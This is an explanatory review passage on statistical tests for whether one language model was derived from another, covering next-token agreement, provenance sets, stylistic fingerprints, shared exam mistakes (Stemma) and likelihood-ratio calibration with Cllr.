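Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. One collection contained 100 fine-tunes of 10 popular base models. The other contained 383 models derived from 57 base models, and 148 models with no known parent. The answer key may contain errors because it came partly from uploaders' labels and, for the larger collection, also from model names and the similarity of weights.

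The main experiment did not give the test a suspected parent. The test picked the base model that agreed most with the suspect and checked whether that model agreed significantly more than all the others. Precision is the share of derivations declared by the test that were real, and recall is the share of real derivations that it found.

| Prompts | Precision, 10 base models | Recall, 10 base models | Precision, 57 base models | Recall, 57 base models |
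|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Results were similar with 500 prompts chosen because the base models tended to disagree on them, but the statistical guarantees don't apply to prompts selected this way.

The test loses precision as the number of prompts grows, which is odd for a statistical test. Nikolić and colleagues explain that with few prompts, only strong resemblances are significant, and these usually come from derivation. With more prompts, weaker resemblances also become significant, and some of these have other causes.

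Precision was close to 100% when the examiner named a suspected parent in advance, as in an accusation. For the smaller collection, the false accusations paired each fine-tune with a random base model other than its parent. The true parent was still among the comparison models, so the wrongly accused model had to be a better match than the true parent for the accusation to succeed. In a real dispute, the product's true base model may be private and therefore missing from the comparison, which could make a false accusation harder to rule out.

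Accusers also don't choose their suspicions at random. Nikolić and colleagues estimate the precision with a named parent as

100 − (100 − P) / (n − 1)

where P is the precision without one and n is the number of base models. If P is 95% and there are ten base models, this gives 99.4%. The improvement arises because a random accuser would seldom happen to pick the one wrong model that the test favours. A licensor who accuses a company because its product already seemed similar to M is much more likely to pick it.

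### Closer than the others is not the same as derived

The test uses random prompts where the Impostors Method uses random subsets of features. Its p-values account for luck in the choice of prompts. Small p-values suggest that M would probably still beat the same comparison models on a new batch of similar prompts. They do not show how M would do against models the examiner left out.

Some model is always the closest, even if none is related to the suspect. Suppose that M and m comparison models are all unrelated to the suspect and that M is typical of the group. M, like each of the others, then has a 1/(m + 1) chance of being the closest, which is 9% with ten comparison models and 20% with four. Using more prompts doesn't reduce this chance, and it makes M's lead more likely to be statistically significant when M is the closest. An examiner who wanted a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000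 would need 999 comparison models, and M would still have to be typical of the group.

The experiments by Nikolić and colleagues fit this reasoning. With only four randomly chosen comparison models, precision fell to 55% in the smaller collection and below 10% in the larger one. The larger collection includes models specialised for areas such as medicine or coding, and four random models will often include nothing similar to them. Even with all the base models and 3,000 prompts, the true parent was not the closest model in 7% of cases in the smaller collection and 11% in the larger one.

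Shared training data can make unrelated models even more alike. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared various models with Pythia-1.4b, from the research group EleutherAI. One was Pythia-1.4b-deduped, which EleutherAI trained separately on the same text collection, the Pile, with duplicates removed. The others included two real fine-tunes of Pythia-1.4b and the ten base models from Nikolić and colleagues' smaller collection. The table gives some of the results.

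| Model | Relation to Pythia-1.4b | Share of prompts with the same next token |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-sft-full | Fine-tune | 0.8205 |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | Independent, nearly the same data | 0.7976 |
| pythia1.4B-finetuned-on-lamini-docs | Fine-tune | 0.7714 |
| Phi-2 | Independent | 0.6453 |
| Gemma-2B | Independent | 0.6322 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Independent | 0.6126 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Independent | 0.4875 |

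The independent Pythia model resembles Pythia-1.4b more than one of Pythia-1.4b's fine-tunes does, so no similarity threshold could accept both fine-tunes and reject the independent model. With the ten base models for comparison, Nikolić and colleagues' test would give a p-value of about 0.00001, wrongly indicating that the two Pythia models are related.

The prompts in this experiment came from the Pile, which most of the models had probably seen in training. Nikolić and colleagues used newly written sentences, which should be fairer. Even so, two smaller Pythia models, trained on the same two versions of the Pile, agreed on 62% of those sentences, while pairs of base models agreed on 33% on average. Kuditipudi and colleagues also point to ProFLingo, another method that compares outputs. By its measure, two versions of Mistral-7B, which they count as independently trained, resembled each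 other more than the first version resembled any of its fine-tunes.

The rates in the table could lead to a second false accusation, this time between models from different developers. Suppose Microsoft suspected that Pythia-1.4b was derived from Phi-2 and used the other nine base models for comparison. If the rates held over 10,000 prompts, Phi-2's small lead over Gemma-2B would have a p-value of about 0.03, and its lead over the rest would be clearer. The test would therefore report a derivation, even though Pythia came out months before Phi-2.

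### Naming a set of ancestors

A model can have several ancestors, such as a parent and a grandparent, but the tests so far identify only one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that returns a set of models, which may be empty. The procedure measures how far each candidate in a pool is from the suspect, for instance by the share of prompts on which their next tokens differ. It then checks whether the closest candidate's distance is unusually small for the pool.

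For each prompt, the check randomly shuffles the measured distances among the candidates, then recalculates how far the closest one stands out. It repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the closest candidate stands out at least as much as in the real data. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, the closest candidate goes into the provenance set and the procedure starts again with the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

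Suppose the candidates' average distances from the suspect are 0.30, 0.45, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67. The first candidate goes into the set, then the second. The other three stay in the pool because their distances are equal.

Qiu and colleagues tested the procedure on 455 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts. Sending that many prompts to a commercial application might be impractical, but results often levelled off with fewer. In pools of 50 candidates that included the suspect's parent and grandparent, the set contained both ancestors in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members. The procedure also did well when the pool contained no ancestors. By contrast, when Qiu and colleagues applied Nikolić and colleagues' test to each candidate in turn, it produced more false positives as the pool grew.

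The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee that, with enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%. This limits how often the procedure misses an ancestor, but not how often it includes an unrelated model. A procedure that always returned all 50 candidates would satisfy the guarantee. So would any answer when the suspect has no ancestor in the pool, because there is nothing to miss. Qiu and colleagues mainly have in mind a first screening before closer checks, where it makes sense to worry more about missed ancestors. Someone who wants to use the result as an accusation should worry more about unrelated models being included.

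The proof also assumes much of what an accuser would need to show. It defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. Every pool has a closest candidate, so under this definition every suspect has an ancestor in the pool. But a grandparent would usually not count, since Qiu and colleagues find that similarity declines with each generation.

Any protection against false accusations comes from the p-value, which is valid if all candidates are equally far from the suspect. In practice, unrelated models differ in their distance from the suspect. In the Pythia experiment, Phi-2's agreement rate was six percentage points above the average for the ten base models. Over 100,000 prompts, that gap would be more than 30 standard errors, so the published procedure should put Phi-2 in the set.

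Yet Qiu and colleagues report average p-values above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestors. The published formulas don't explain why the procedure is so tolerant of ordinary differences between unrelated models, so it would be useful for others to repeat the experiment with candidates chosen for their similarity to the suspect. Qiu and colleagues found that larger pools made the results somewhat worse for suspects with one ancestor or none. They suspect this is because a larger pool is more likely to include models from the same family as the true source.

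### Choosing comparison models

The result depends heavily on the comparison models, so an examiner has to choose them carefully. Nikolić and colleagues describe two problems. If the comparison models are too different from M, an ordinary resemblance between M and the suspect will look like evidence of derivation. If some of them are derived from M, they will also resemble the suspect and may hide a real derivation. The Impostors Method has the first problem when the impostors write in another genre.

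The models compared with M should come from about the same period. Pasquini and colleagues note that a model asked for its data cutoff date sometimes gives the correct one. Two unrelated models from the same year may well give the same date, and that match would look rare if the comparison models were older.

The comparison models should also be similar to M in size and type. In the Pythia experiment, Qwen2-1.5B agreed with Pythia-1.4b on 61% of prompts, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct agreed with it on only 49%. The two Qwen models belong to different generations, but part of the gap may be because Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was further trained to follow instructions and Pythia-1.4b was not. If M is a chat model, the comparison models should probably be chat models too.

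Kuditipudi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on size and family. Their method looks for traces of the order of M's training data, and it uses an independent reference model to adjust for some texts being easier to predict than others. For Pythia-6.9b-deduped, the signal was by far the strongest with Pythia-6.9b as the reference and much weaker with the smallest Pythia model or Llama 3 8B.

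The comparison models' language and specialty matter for the same reason. Two independent medical models may give similar answers because both specialize in medicine, so general-purpose models are a poor comparison for either. Suitable comparison models may not exist. Nikolić and colleagues left non-English models out of their larger collection because they had no comparison models for them, so the accuracy figures for that collection may not apply to a product that works in, say, Thai.

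Training data is the hardest thing to match. Ideally, the comparison model would be trained from scratch on the same data as M. Pythia has a near match because EleutherAI trained two versions of it, but most models don't. The data is often secret, and training a second large model on it could cost millions of dollars. Without a matched model, an examiner may be able to say that the suspect is closer to M than to any other available model, but not how much of that closeness is due to shared data.

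Close relatives of M, such as its parent or other fine-tunes of that parent, need a separate comparison. A suspect derived from M will probably resemble them too, so if the examiner groups them with the unrelated models, M might not be the best match by a significant margin. But if the examiner leaves them out altogether, M may match the suspect much better than every unrelated model does, even if the suspect is only M's sibling. The examiner could first compare M with unrelated models, to see whether the suspect belongs to M's family, and then with its relatives, to see whether M is a better match than they are. The second comparison may well be inconclusive if M differs little from its parent.

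The comparison models' labels are also worth checking. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the Hugging Face model named pythia-2.8b-deduped carried strong traces of the ordinary Pythia models' training order and none of the deduplicated models' order. They think it is probably mislabelled.

Finally, an examiner can stage false accusations to see how often the test goes wrong. The examiner takes a suspect of known origin, accuses each unrelated model in turn of being its source, and uses the rest for comparison. The examiner should leave the suspect's true parent out of the comparison group to imitate a real dispute. Richardeau and colleagues do something similar when they hide known configurations to set their threshold for "unknown". The number of models again limits what can be learned. If the test makes no mistakes in ten independent trials, its false positive rate could still be as high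 as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 57 trials and no mistakes, the limit is about 5%.

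## Which behaviour of the application should be compared?

The test by Nikolić and colleagues compares the first token each model adds to an unfinished sentence. Other researchers compare the style of long answers, the spread of answers to a repeated one-word question, or the mistakes models make in exams.

A test of derivation should compare behaviour that M's descendants inherit and unrelated models rarely show. The behaviour should also persist under the prompts and settings that an operator applies. Some behaviours identify a model very accurately but change so much in fine-tuning that they are poor evidence of derivation.

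### Style in free text

Style is the nearest equivalent to what forensic linguists study, and models differ in it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models and trained a classifier on 10,000 of them per model. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing. It still scored 88.9% after they removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so word choice carries much of the information. For example, GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to use "according to" and "based on".

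In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three different classifiers to recognise four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models). Their system names a family only if all three classifiers agree, and otherwise abstains. The classifiers disagreed on about 1% of 200,000 test texts from these families. On the rest, precision was 99.88% and the false positive rate was 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. If the classifiers had made mistakes independently, the false positive rate would have been about 1 in 11 million, so they evidently tend to make the same mistakes.

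They then tried the system on four models from outside the four families, using 13,000 prompts. It abstained on all texts by Grok-1, 99.3% of those by Phi-4 and 65% of those by Mixtral, but it attributed 74.2% of the texts by DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI. OpenAI had not released the weights of its chat models at the time, so DeepSeek-R1 is very unlikely to have been built on one of them. The system's false positive rate of 0.04% would not have predicted this result.

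Distillation is one possible reason for such a resemblance, and two experiments by Sun and colleagues show how strongly it can affect style. In one, they fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In the other, they fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, the first on Llama's answers and the second on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

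Style therefore seems to follow the texts used in fine-tuning much more than the parameters that a model started from. A classifier could tell even Qwen2.5-7B and its own instruction-tuned version apart with 96.8% accuracy. Style can still be evidence of derivation, because two models that a classifier can separate may be more alike than unrelated models are. But an examiner who finds that an application writes like M should consider distillation at least as seriously as derivation. The distinction may not matter to a licensor such as Google, whose older Gemma terms cover both.

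A model's style also changes with the kind of text, as a person's does. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that models of one family write in similar styles, but that the profile of OpenAI's davinci model differed between two collections of texts.

*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale with GhostWriteBench, a collection of 325 books written by ten recent models and averaging 49,000 words each. The paper's own method, TRACE, runs each book through a small language model, GPT-2, and records the entropy of its prediction at every token, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. It then plots each value against the next and smooths the points into a density map on a 50 × 50 grid. To attribute a new book, TRACE finds the most similar map among books of known origin, and abstains if that map isn't similar enough.

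The table gives results with the larger training sets. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each model and then averages the results over the models. A perfect score is 1. In the last column, the book's true source was missing from the training data, so the right response was to abstain.

| Method | Familiar genres | New genres | Source missing from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
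| Word and character sequences (N-gram) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Neural classifier (DeTeCtive) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, first similarity measure | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, second similarity measure | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Scores fell moderately when the genre changed and much more when the true source was not among the known models. TRACE's lead in the last column is uncertain because scores there varied by about 0.2 between random splits of the data. When the unknown sources were human authors, both versions of TRACE in the table scored a perfect 1.00, so recognising that no known model wrote a book seems far easier when a person wrote it than when another model did.

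Shetty and colleagues regard texts under 10,000 tokens as an open problem for TRACE, and a chatbot's answer is usually much shorter than that. An examiner could join many answers together, but nobody has shown that TRACE would work on the combined text as it does on a book.

### One-word answers

Very short answers can also identify a model if the examiner repeats the question. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own favourites. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

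Bruckner put ten such tasks to 165 models, including naming a colour, an animal or a city and flipping a coin. Each task was written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 prompts, and most models answered every prompt 30 times. The 326,000 answers cost less than $35.

To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each prompt and averages it over the prompts. If P and Q are the two models' distributions and A is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

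JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / A) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / A)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' answer distributions, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Suppose one model always answers "heads" and another answers "heads" half the time. The average distribution is 75% heads and 25% tails. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from this average is 0.42 for the first model and 0.21 for the second, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is half their total, 0.31.

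For the main test, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared one half either with the other half or with half of another model's answers. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of same-model pairs and accepted 7.3% of different-model pairs. This equal error rate was 10.6% with eight prompts instead of 40.

An error rate of 7.3% would be too high for an accusation, although some of the false matches were between models of the same family. More importantly, the test checks whether two sets of answers come from the same model, not whether one model derives from another.

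Bruckner's results on model families are more relevant to whether one model was built from another. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. One model built on DeepSeek V3 was closest to three DeepSeek models, and one vendor's supposedly in-house model matched an open Qwen model. But NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super, a documented Llama derivative, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner attributes this to heavy further training.

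*TokenPrint* (2026) provides some evidence that first tokens reveal a model's base better than they reveal its teacher. It examined five models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first for one of the five and second for the others, behind either a close relative of the base or another distilled model. The ranking used measurements from near the models' final layers, which an outsider cannot take. In a separate comparison that included DeepSeek-V3, the distilled models didn't stand out from other models by Chinese developers (p = 0.13). This comparison covered only 13 models, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the teacher.

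Answer distributions also depend on how the operator serves the model. Bruckner measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random true match looks more similar than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.971 when the reference and test answers came from the same mix of providers, but 0.880 when the reference answers came from one company's servers and the test answers from another's.

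The examiner has even less control over a finished application. Bruckner chose the system prompt and set the temperature to 1, but a chatbot's operator normally decides both. Lowering the temperature makes M's most likely answers more frequent, so an application with a lower setting would look different from M even if it ran M unchanged. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before they answer, because the reasoning may change which word they produce.

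The same problem affects longer answers. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far fingerprints of free-text answers moved when the settings changed, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved them by 0.975 on average, slightly more than the 0.943 between different models of one family. Lowering it to 0.7 moved them by 0.992, about the same as switching to another family.

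They address this by collecting reference answers from each known model at several settings and looking for the nearest match. This method identified the right model out of 115 in 81% of cases, across 36 combinations of settings. The true model was always on the list, so the test didn't measure how often an unlisted model would produce a close match.

### When a shared mistake is informative

Mistakes that an application shares with the given model can suggest that it is built on that model, but only if other models seldom make them. Similarly, a teacher may suspect copying if two pupils give the same strange wrong answer, but pupils who both get a question right may simply have studied.

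Many mistakes are too common among language models to help identify one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, and on seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

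The amount of overlap also depends on which two models are compared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. For four pairs of models on a set of difficult science questions, this share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465.

The likelihood ratio depends on how rare the shared feature is, as with the phrase "I then" in the Bentley case. Suppose a derivative of M would certainly repeat one of M's mistakes. If 60% of unrelated models also make that mistake, the ratio is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, which is almost worthless as evidence. If only 5% make it, the ratio is 1 / 0.05, or 20.

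Very high overlap in wrong answers can still be striking even when the questions are not specially selected. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and a later Llama model that can process images, probably built on it, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

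### How Stemma picks its questions

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, turn rare mistakes into a test. The examiner needs M's token probabilities, which anyone can calculate for an open-weight model, but only text answers from the suspect. The procedure is:

1. Draw 3,000 questions at random from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.
2. Put each question to M four times, rotating the answers so that each appears once as A, B, C and D. This separates a preference for an answer from a preference for a letter.
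3. Keep the question if M picks the same wrong answer at least three times out of four. M must also, on average, give it at least as high a probability as the best alternative.
4. Put the question to an unrelated "background" model, by default Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Drop the question if this model picks the same wrong answer two or more times out of four.
5. Rank the remaining questions and keep the best 40.
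6. Put these to the suspect in all four arrangements. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match M's mistake. An unreadable answer counts as a mismatch.

The ranking in step 5 favours mistakes that M makes confidently and the background model doesn't make:

score = r − 0.5 × b

Here r is M's margin in favour of the wrong answer, and b is how often the background model chooses that answer. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average of the remaining questions, and r is capped to lie between −2 and 2. A question with r = 1.5 and b = −0.8 scores 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. A question with a margin of 3, capped at 2, and b = 1.25 scores 2 − 0.63 = 1.37, so the less extreme but rarer mistake ranks higher.

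Selecting the questions makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as M. With 40 random questions, its instruction-tuned version agreed with it on 32, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B agreed with it on 21. With 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B on 10, which is what random guessing would produce.

The main evaluation used 56 models in seven lineages, each with a base model, its instruction-tuned version and six other relatives. Each base and instruction-tuned model served as M in turn and was tested against the 55 other models as suspects. This gave 770 pairs, 98 related and 672 unrelated. The next table shows what each stage of the selection contributes.

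| How the 40 questions were chosen | AUC | Related pairs found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| At random from those M gets wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| At random from those that pass steps 3 and 4 | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| Full procedure with ranking | 0.967 | 87.8% |

The full procedure found 86 of the 98 related pairs and wrongly flagged at most six of the 672 unrelated ones. It also remained accurate when Zhang and colleagues changed the application around the model. They varied the system prompt, the sampling settings, whether the model retrieved documents and whether it reasoned step by step, and in one variant they had it pretend to be Stephen Hawking. The AUC over these 1,260 pairs was 0.995.

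The false positive rate may be higher than 1% in a real case. The 1% figure comes from a threshold chosen after seeing the scores of the same pairs, whereas an examiner would have to fix the threshold beforehand. The 672 unrelated pairs also come from only seven model families, so they cover only 21 combinations of families. If two of those families shared M's unusual mistakes, many pairs could be false positives at once.

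The evaluation counts any two models of the same lineage as related, including siblings and cases where the suspect is M's parent. A high score is therefore evidence that the suspect belongs to M's family, but it doesn't show that anyone used M itself.

### Prompt formats as a kind of register

The same evaluation included next-token agreement, the measure that Nikolić and colleagues use. A base model normally receives plain text and continues it, while a chat model receives text in a template with markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Some templates also add a default system prompt. Zhang and colleagues first queried each model in its usual format, then repeated the comparison using plain text for every model.

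| Method | AUC, usual format for each model | AUC, plain text for all |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 0.652 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 0.807 |
| Next-token agreement | 0.556 | 0.988 |
| LLMPrint, reduced version | 0.516 | 0.625 |

Next-token agreement had the highest AUC when every model received plain text, but was close to guessing when formats were mixed. Differences in how models treat the input could explain the drop. A base model that receives "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate" will probably continue with a word like "operation", while a chat model may treat the fragment as a message and start a reply with "It". Their first tokens will then differ even if their parameters are almost the same.

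Register, the variety of language that suits a situation, causes a similar problem in human writing. The Impostors Method, for instance, becomes much less accurate when the impostors' texts come from a different genre. Multiple-choice questions work a little like content masking because they remove most of what the situation adds to an answer and leave only the choice between four options.

Mismatched formats may be only part of the explanation. When M was an instruction-tuned model, most of the suspects used a chat template too, yet next-token agreement reached only 0.722. Replies to a sentence fragment may begin with stock words that reveal little about the model. Zhang and colleagues also used only the rate of agreement with M, without the comparison models central to Nikolić and colleagues' test, so the full test might have done better.

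An examiner can avoid the obvious mismatch by running M in a chat template when the suspect is a chatbot, but usually won't know the operator's system prompt. Even with plain text throughout, Stemma did better when false accusations had to be rare, finding 89.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate compared with 81.6% for next-token agreement.

Zhang and colleagues tested a reduced version of LLMPrint, the method of Hu, Jiang and colleagues, so the figures are not a fair measure of the full method. They used 100 word pairs instead of 300, and 200 optimisation steps for each pair instead of 1,000, because they estimated that the full version would take more than 240 days on one graphics processor.

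*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's outputs lose much of the information in its parameters, but that the changes in output caused by small changes in input preserve more of it. Its method, ZeroPrint, therefore replaces a few words in a prompt with similar ones and measures how the answers change. ZeroPrint beat the other black-box methods in the paper's own experiments, but such rankings depend heavily on the evaluation.

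Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, apply a related idea to multiple-choice questions. Their method, BReF, makes 13 small edits to each question and records how the probabilities of the four answers change. It then compares the direction of these changes on the 25 questions where the edits affect both models most strongly. BReF identified the documented parent of each of the 22 models tested, from up to 19 candidates. Comparing only the chosen answers identified the parent for 14 models, and ZeroPrint did so for seven.

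BReF needs more than 13,000 queries per model and the probabilities of all four options, which a finished application rarely exposes. Its scores separated parents from unrelated models with an AUC of 1.000, but from other members of the same family with an AUC of only 0.897.

### Copying errors in manuscripts

Zhang and colleagues named their method after the stemma, a family tree of the surviving copies of a text, and don't compare it to authorship verification. Before printing, people copied texts by hand and made mistakes. If one copyist left out a line, anyone who worked from that copy would probably leave it out too. Scholars use such shared errors to work out how the copies are related. They give little weight to errors that two copyists could easily make independently.

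In the analogy, each model corresponds to a manuscript, each exam question to a place in the text, and each answer to the manuscript's wording at that place. Zhang and colleagues liken methods that compare how responses look to the study of handwriting and materials, which can reveal much about a manuscript but less about where its text came from.

Manuscript copying is a better model for derivation than authorship is. When an application runs M unchanged, the problem is like authorship, because two sets of texts may have the same source. But a fine-tuned model is an altered copy of M, and somebody else may have made the alterations, which can happen to a manuscript but has no equivalent in human authors. The comparison with manuscripts also helps to explain why style is a poor guide. A new copyist's handwriting replaces the old one's but many of the old errors remain, much as fine-tuning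 can give a model a new style while leaving many of its mistakes in place.

The analogy also suggests how to deal with siblings. Two manuscripts with the same error may both be copies of a lost third one. To argue that one is a copy of the other, a scholar looks for errors that first arose in the supposed original. An examiner could choose questions that M gets wrong and M's parent gets right. Stemma doesn't do this, since its background model is unrelated to M. If M differs little from its parent, there may be few such questions. Merged models are like manuscripts copied from two sources at once, which combine the errors of both.

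The comparison is weakest on where errors come from. A copyist's slip usually begins with one person on one occasion, but models trained on the same data can learn the same mistake from it. A model distilled from M's answers may also learn the wrong ones.

The rarity check in step 4 offers only partial protection, because Phi-3.5 may not have seen the data that M and an unrelated suspect share. Zhang and colleagues included three separate Qwen lineages, which have similar designs and training methods, as difficult unrelated cases. A harder test would use two models trained separately on nearly identical data. The two versions of Pythia fit, but they are probably too weak to answer exam questions consistently, so someone would have to find or train a more capable pair.

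## How is a similarity score turned into a calibrated strength of evidence?

Suppose a suspect application repeats 70% of the mistakes that Stemma selected for M. The strength of this evidence depends on how often derivatives of M score around 70% and how often unrelated models do. Forensic scientists solve the same problem for texts, voices and glass fragments by scoring pairs whose origin they know and using the results to convert a new similarity score into a likelihood ratio (LR).

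### Who supplies which number

An LR is useful because of Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

or, in words, posterior odds = LR × prior odds. E is the evidence, such as the score. The prior odds express how probable H₁ is compared with H₂ before anyone considers E, and the posterior odds express the same comparison afterwards. If the prior odds are 1 to 20 and the LR is 100, the posterior odds are 100 to 20, or 5 to 1. That is a probability of 83%, provided that one of the two hypotheses must be true.

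Under this rule, the examiner supplies the LR, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds, which depend on everything else in the case, such as whether the candidate had a motive. An examiner who testified that the candidate probably wrote a letter would be making assumptions about matters outside linguistics.

In a dispute over a model, the court, the licensor or the customer sets the prior odds. They might consider whether the company could have afforded to train its own model, and how many other open-weight models would have suited the product.

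An LR of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times as probable if H₁ is true as it is if H₂ is true. People often misread it as meaning that H₁ is 100 times as probable as H₂, which is correct only when the prior odds are even.

### Shifting and scaling the score

The usual way to convert scores is logistic-regression calibration. The examiner collects pairs of texts, some by the same author and some by different authors, calculates a score for each pair and fits a line:

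log LR = α + β × score

α shifts the scores and β scales them. Suppose the Impostors Method gives a score of 0.87 and the fit gives α = −2 and β = 4, using base-10 logarithms. The log LR is then −2 + 4 × 0.87 = 1.48, so the LR is about 30. A score of 0.5 would give an LR of 1, so winning half of the rounds would not be evidence either way.

The fit picks the α and β that make the known labels of the pairs most probable. But logistic regression estimates posterior odds, which depend on how many pairs of each kind the examiner happened to collect. Barlow and colleagues avoid this by treating the two kinds of pair as equally common, so the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds equal the LR.

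Another option is to divide out the prior odds afterwards. McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* to estimate LRs for pairs of activities, such as driving and running, from a phone's stored movement data. Their system produces a calibrated probability p, then divides the odds p / (1 − p) by the ratio of the two activities in the training data.

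In the Stemma evaluation, the ratio of related to unrelated pairs was 98/672, or 0.146. If a system trained on these pairs gave a new pair an 80% probability of being related, the posterior odds would be 4 and the likelihood ratio would be 4 / 0.146, or about 27.

McCarthy and colleagues took two precautions that would also make sense for language models. They put all of a participant's data in either the training set or the validation set, so that the system was never validated on someone whose movements it had been trained on. For language models, this would mean putting each model family entirely in one set or the other. They also capped very high and very low LRs because there is little data at the extremes; a few hundred unrelated pairs, for example, cannot support an LR of a million.

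### Measuring the error with Cllr

LRs are well calibrated if their size matches experience. An LR of 20, for example, should be 20 times as common among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. The usual error measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × [ (1/Nₛ) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ]

The first sum covers the Nₛ same-source pairs and the second covers the N_d different-source pairs. Each pair adds a penalty, which is close to 0 if the LR strongly favors the correct hypothesis, exactly 1 if the LR is 1, and large if the LR strongly favors the wrong one. Here is an example with six pairs. The last two columns show the effect of halving every log LR, which is the same as taking the square root of every LR.

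| Pair | LR | Cost | LR after halving the log | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Same source | 10 | 0.14 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| Same source | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| Different source | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Different source | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Different source | 20 | 4.39 | 4.47 | 2.45 |
| **Cllr** | | **1.05** | | **0.80** |

Four of the six original LRs favor the correct hypothesis, but Cllr is above 1, so a court would do better to ignore this system. Most of the penalty comes from the LR of 20 for a different-source pair. Halving the log LRs leaves the ranking of the pairs unchanged, so the system is no better at distinguishing same-source from different-source pairs, but it is less overconfident, which is enough to make it useful.

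*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) splits Cllr into two parts. The first, the minimum Cllr, is what remains after an algorithm assigns the best possible LRs without changing the order of the scores. It measures how well the system separates the two kinds of pair. The rest is calibration error. In the example, the original Cllr is 1.05 and the minimum is 0.46, so more than half of the original is calibration error. The algorithm uses the right answers for these same six pairs, so the system should not be expected to reach 0.46 on new pairs.

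A system that always gives an LR of 1 has a Cllr of 1. It is perfectly calibrated and never misleads anyone, but it is useless because its output never favors either hypothesis.

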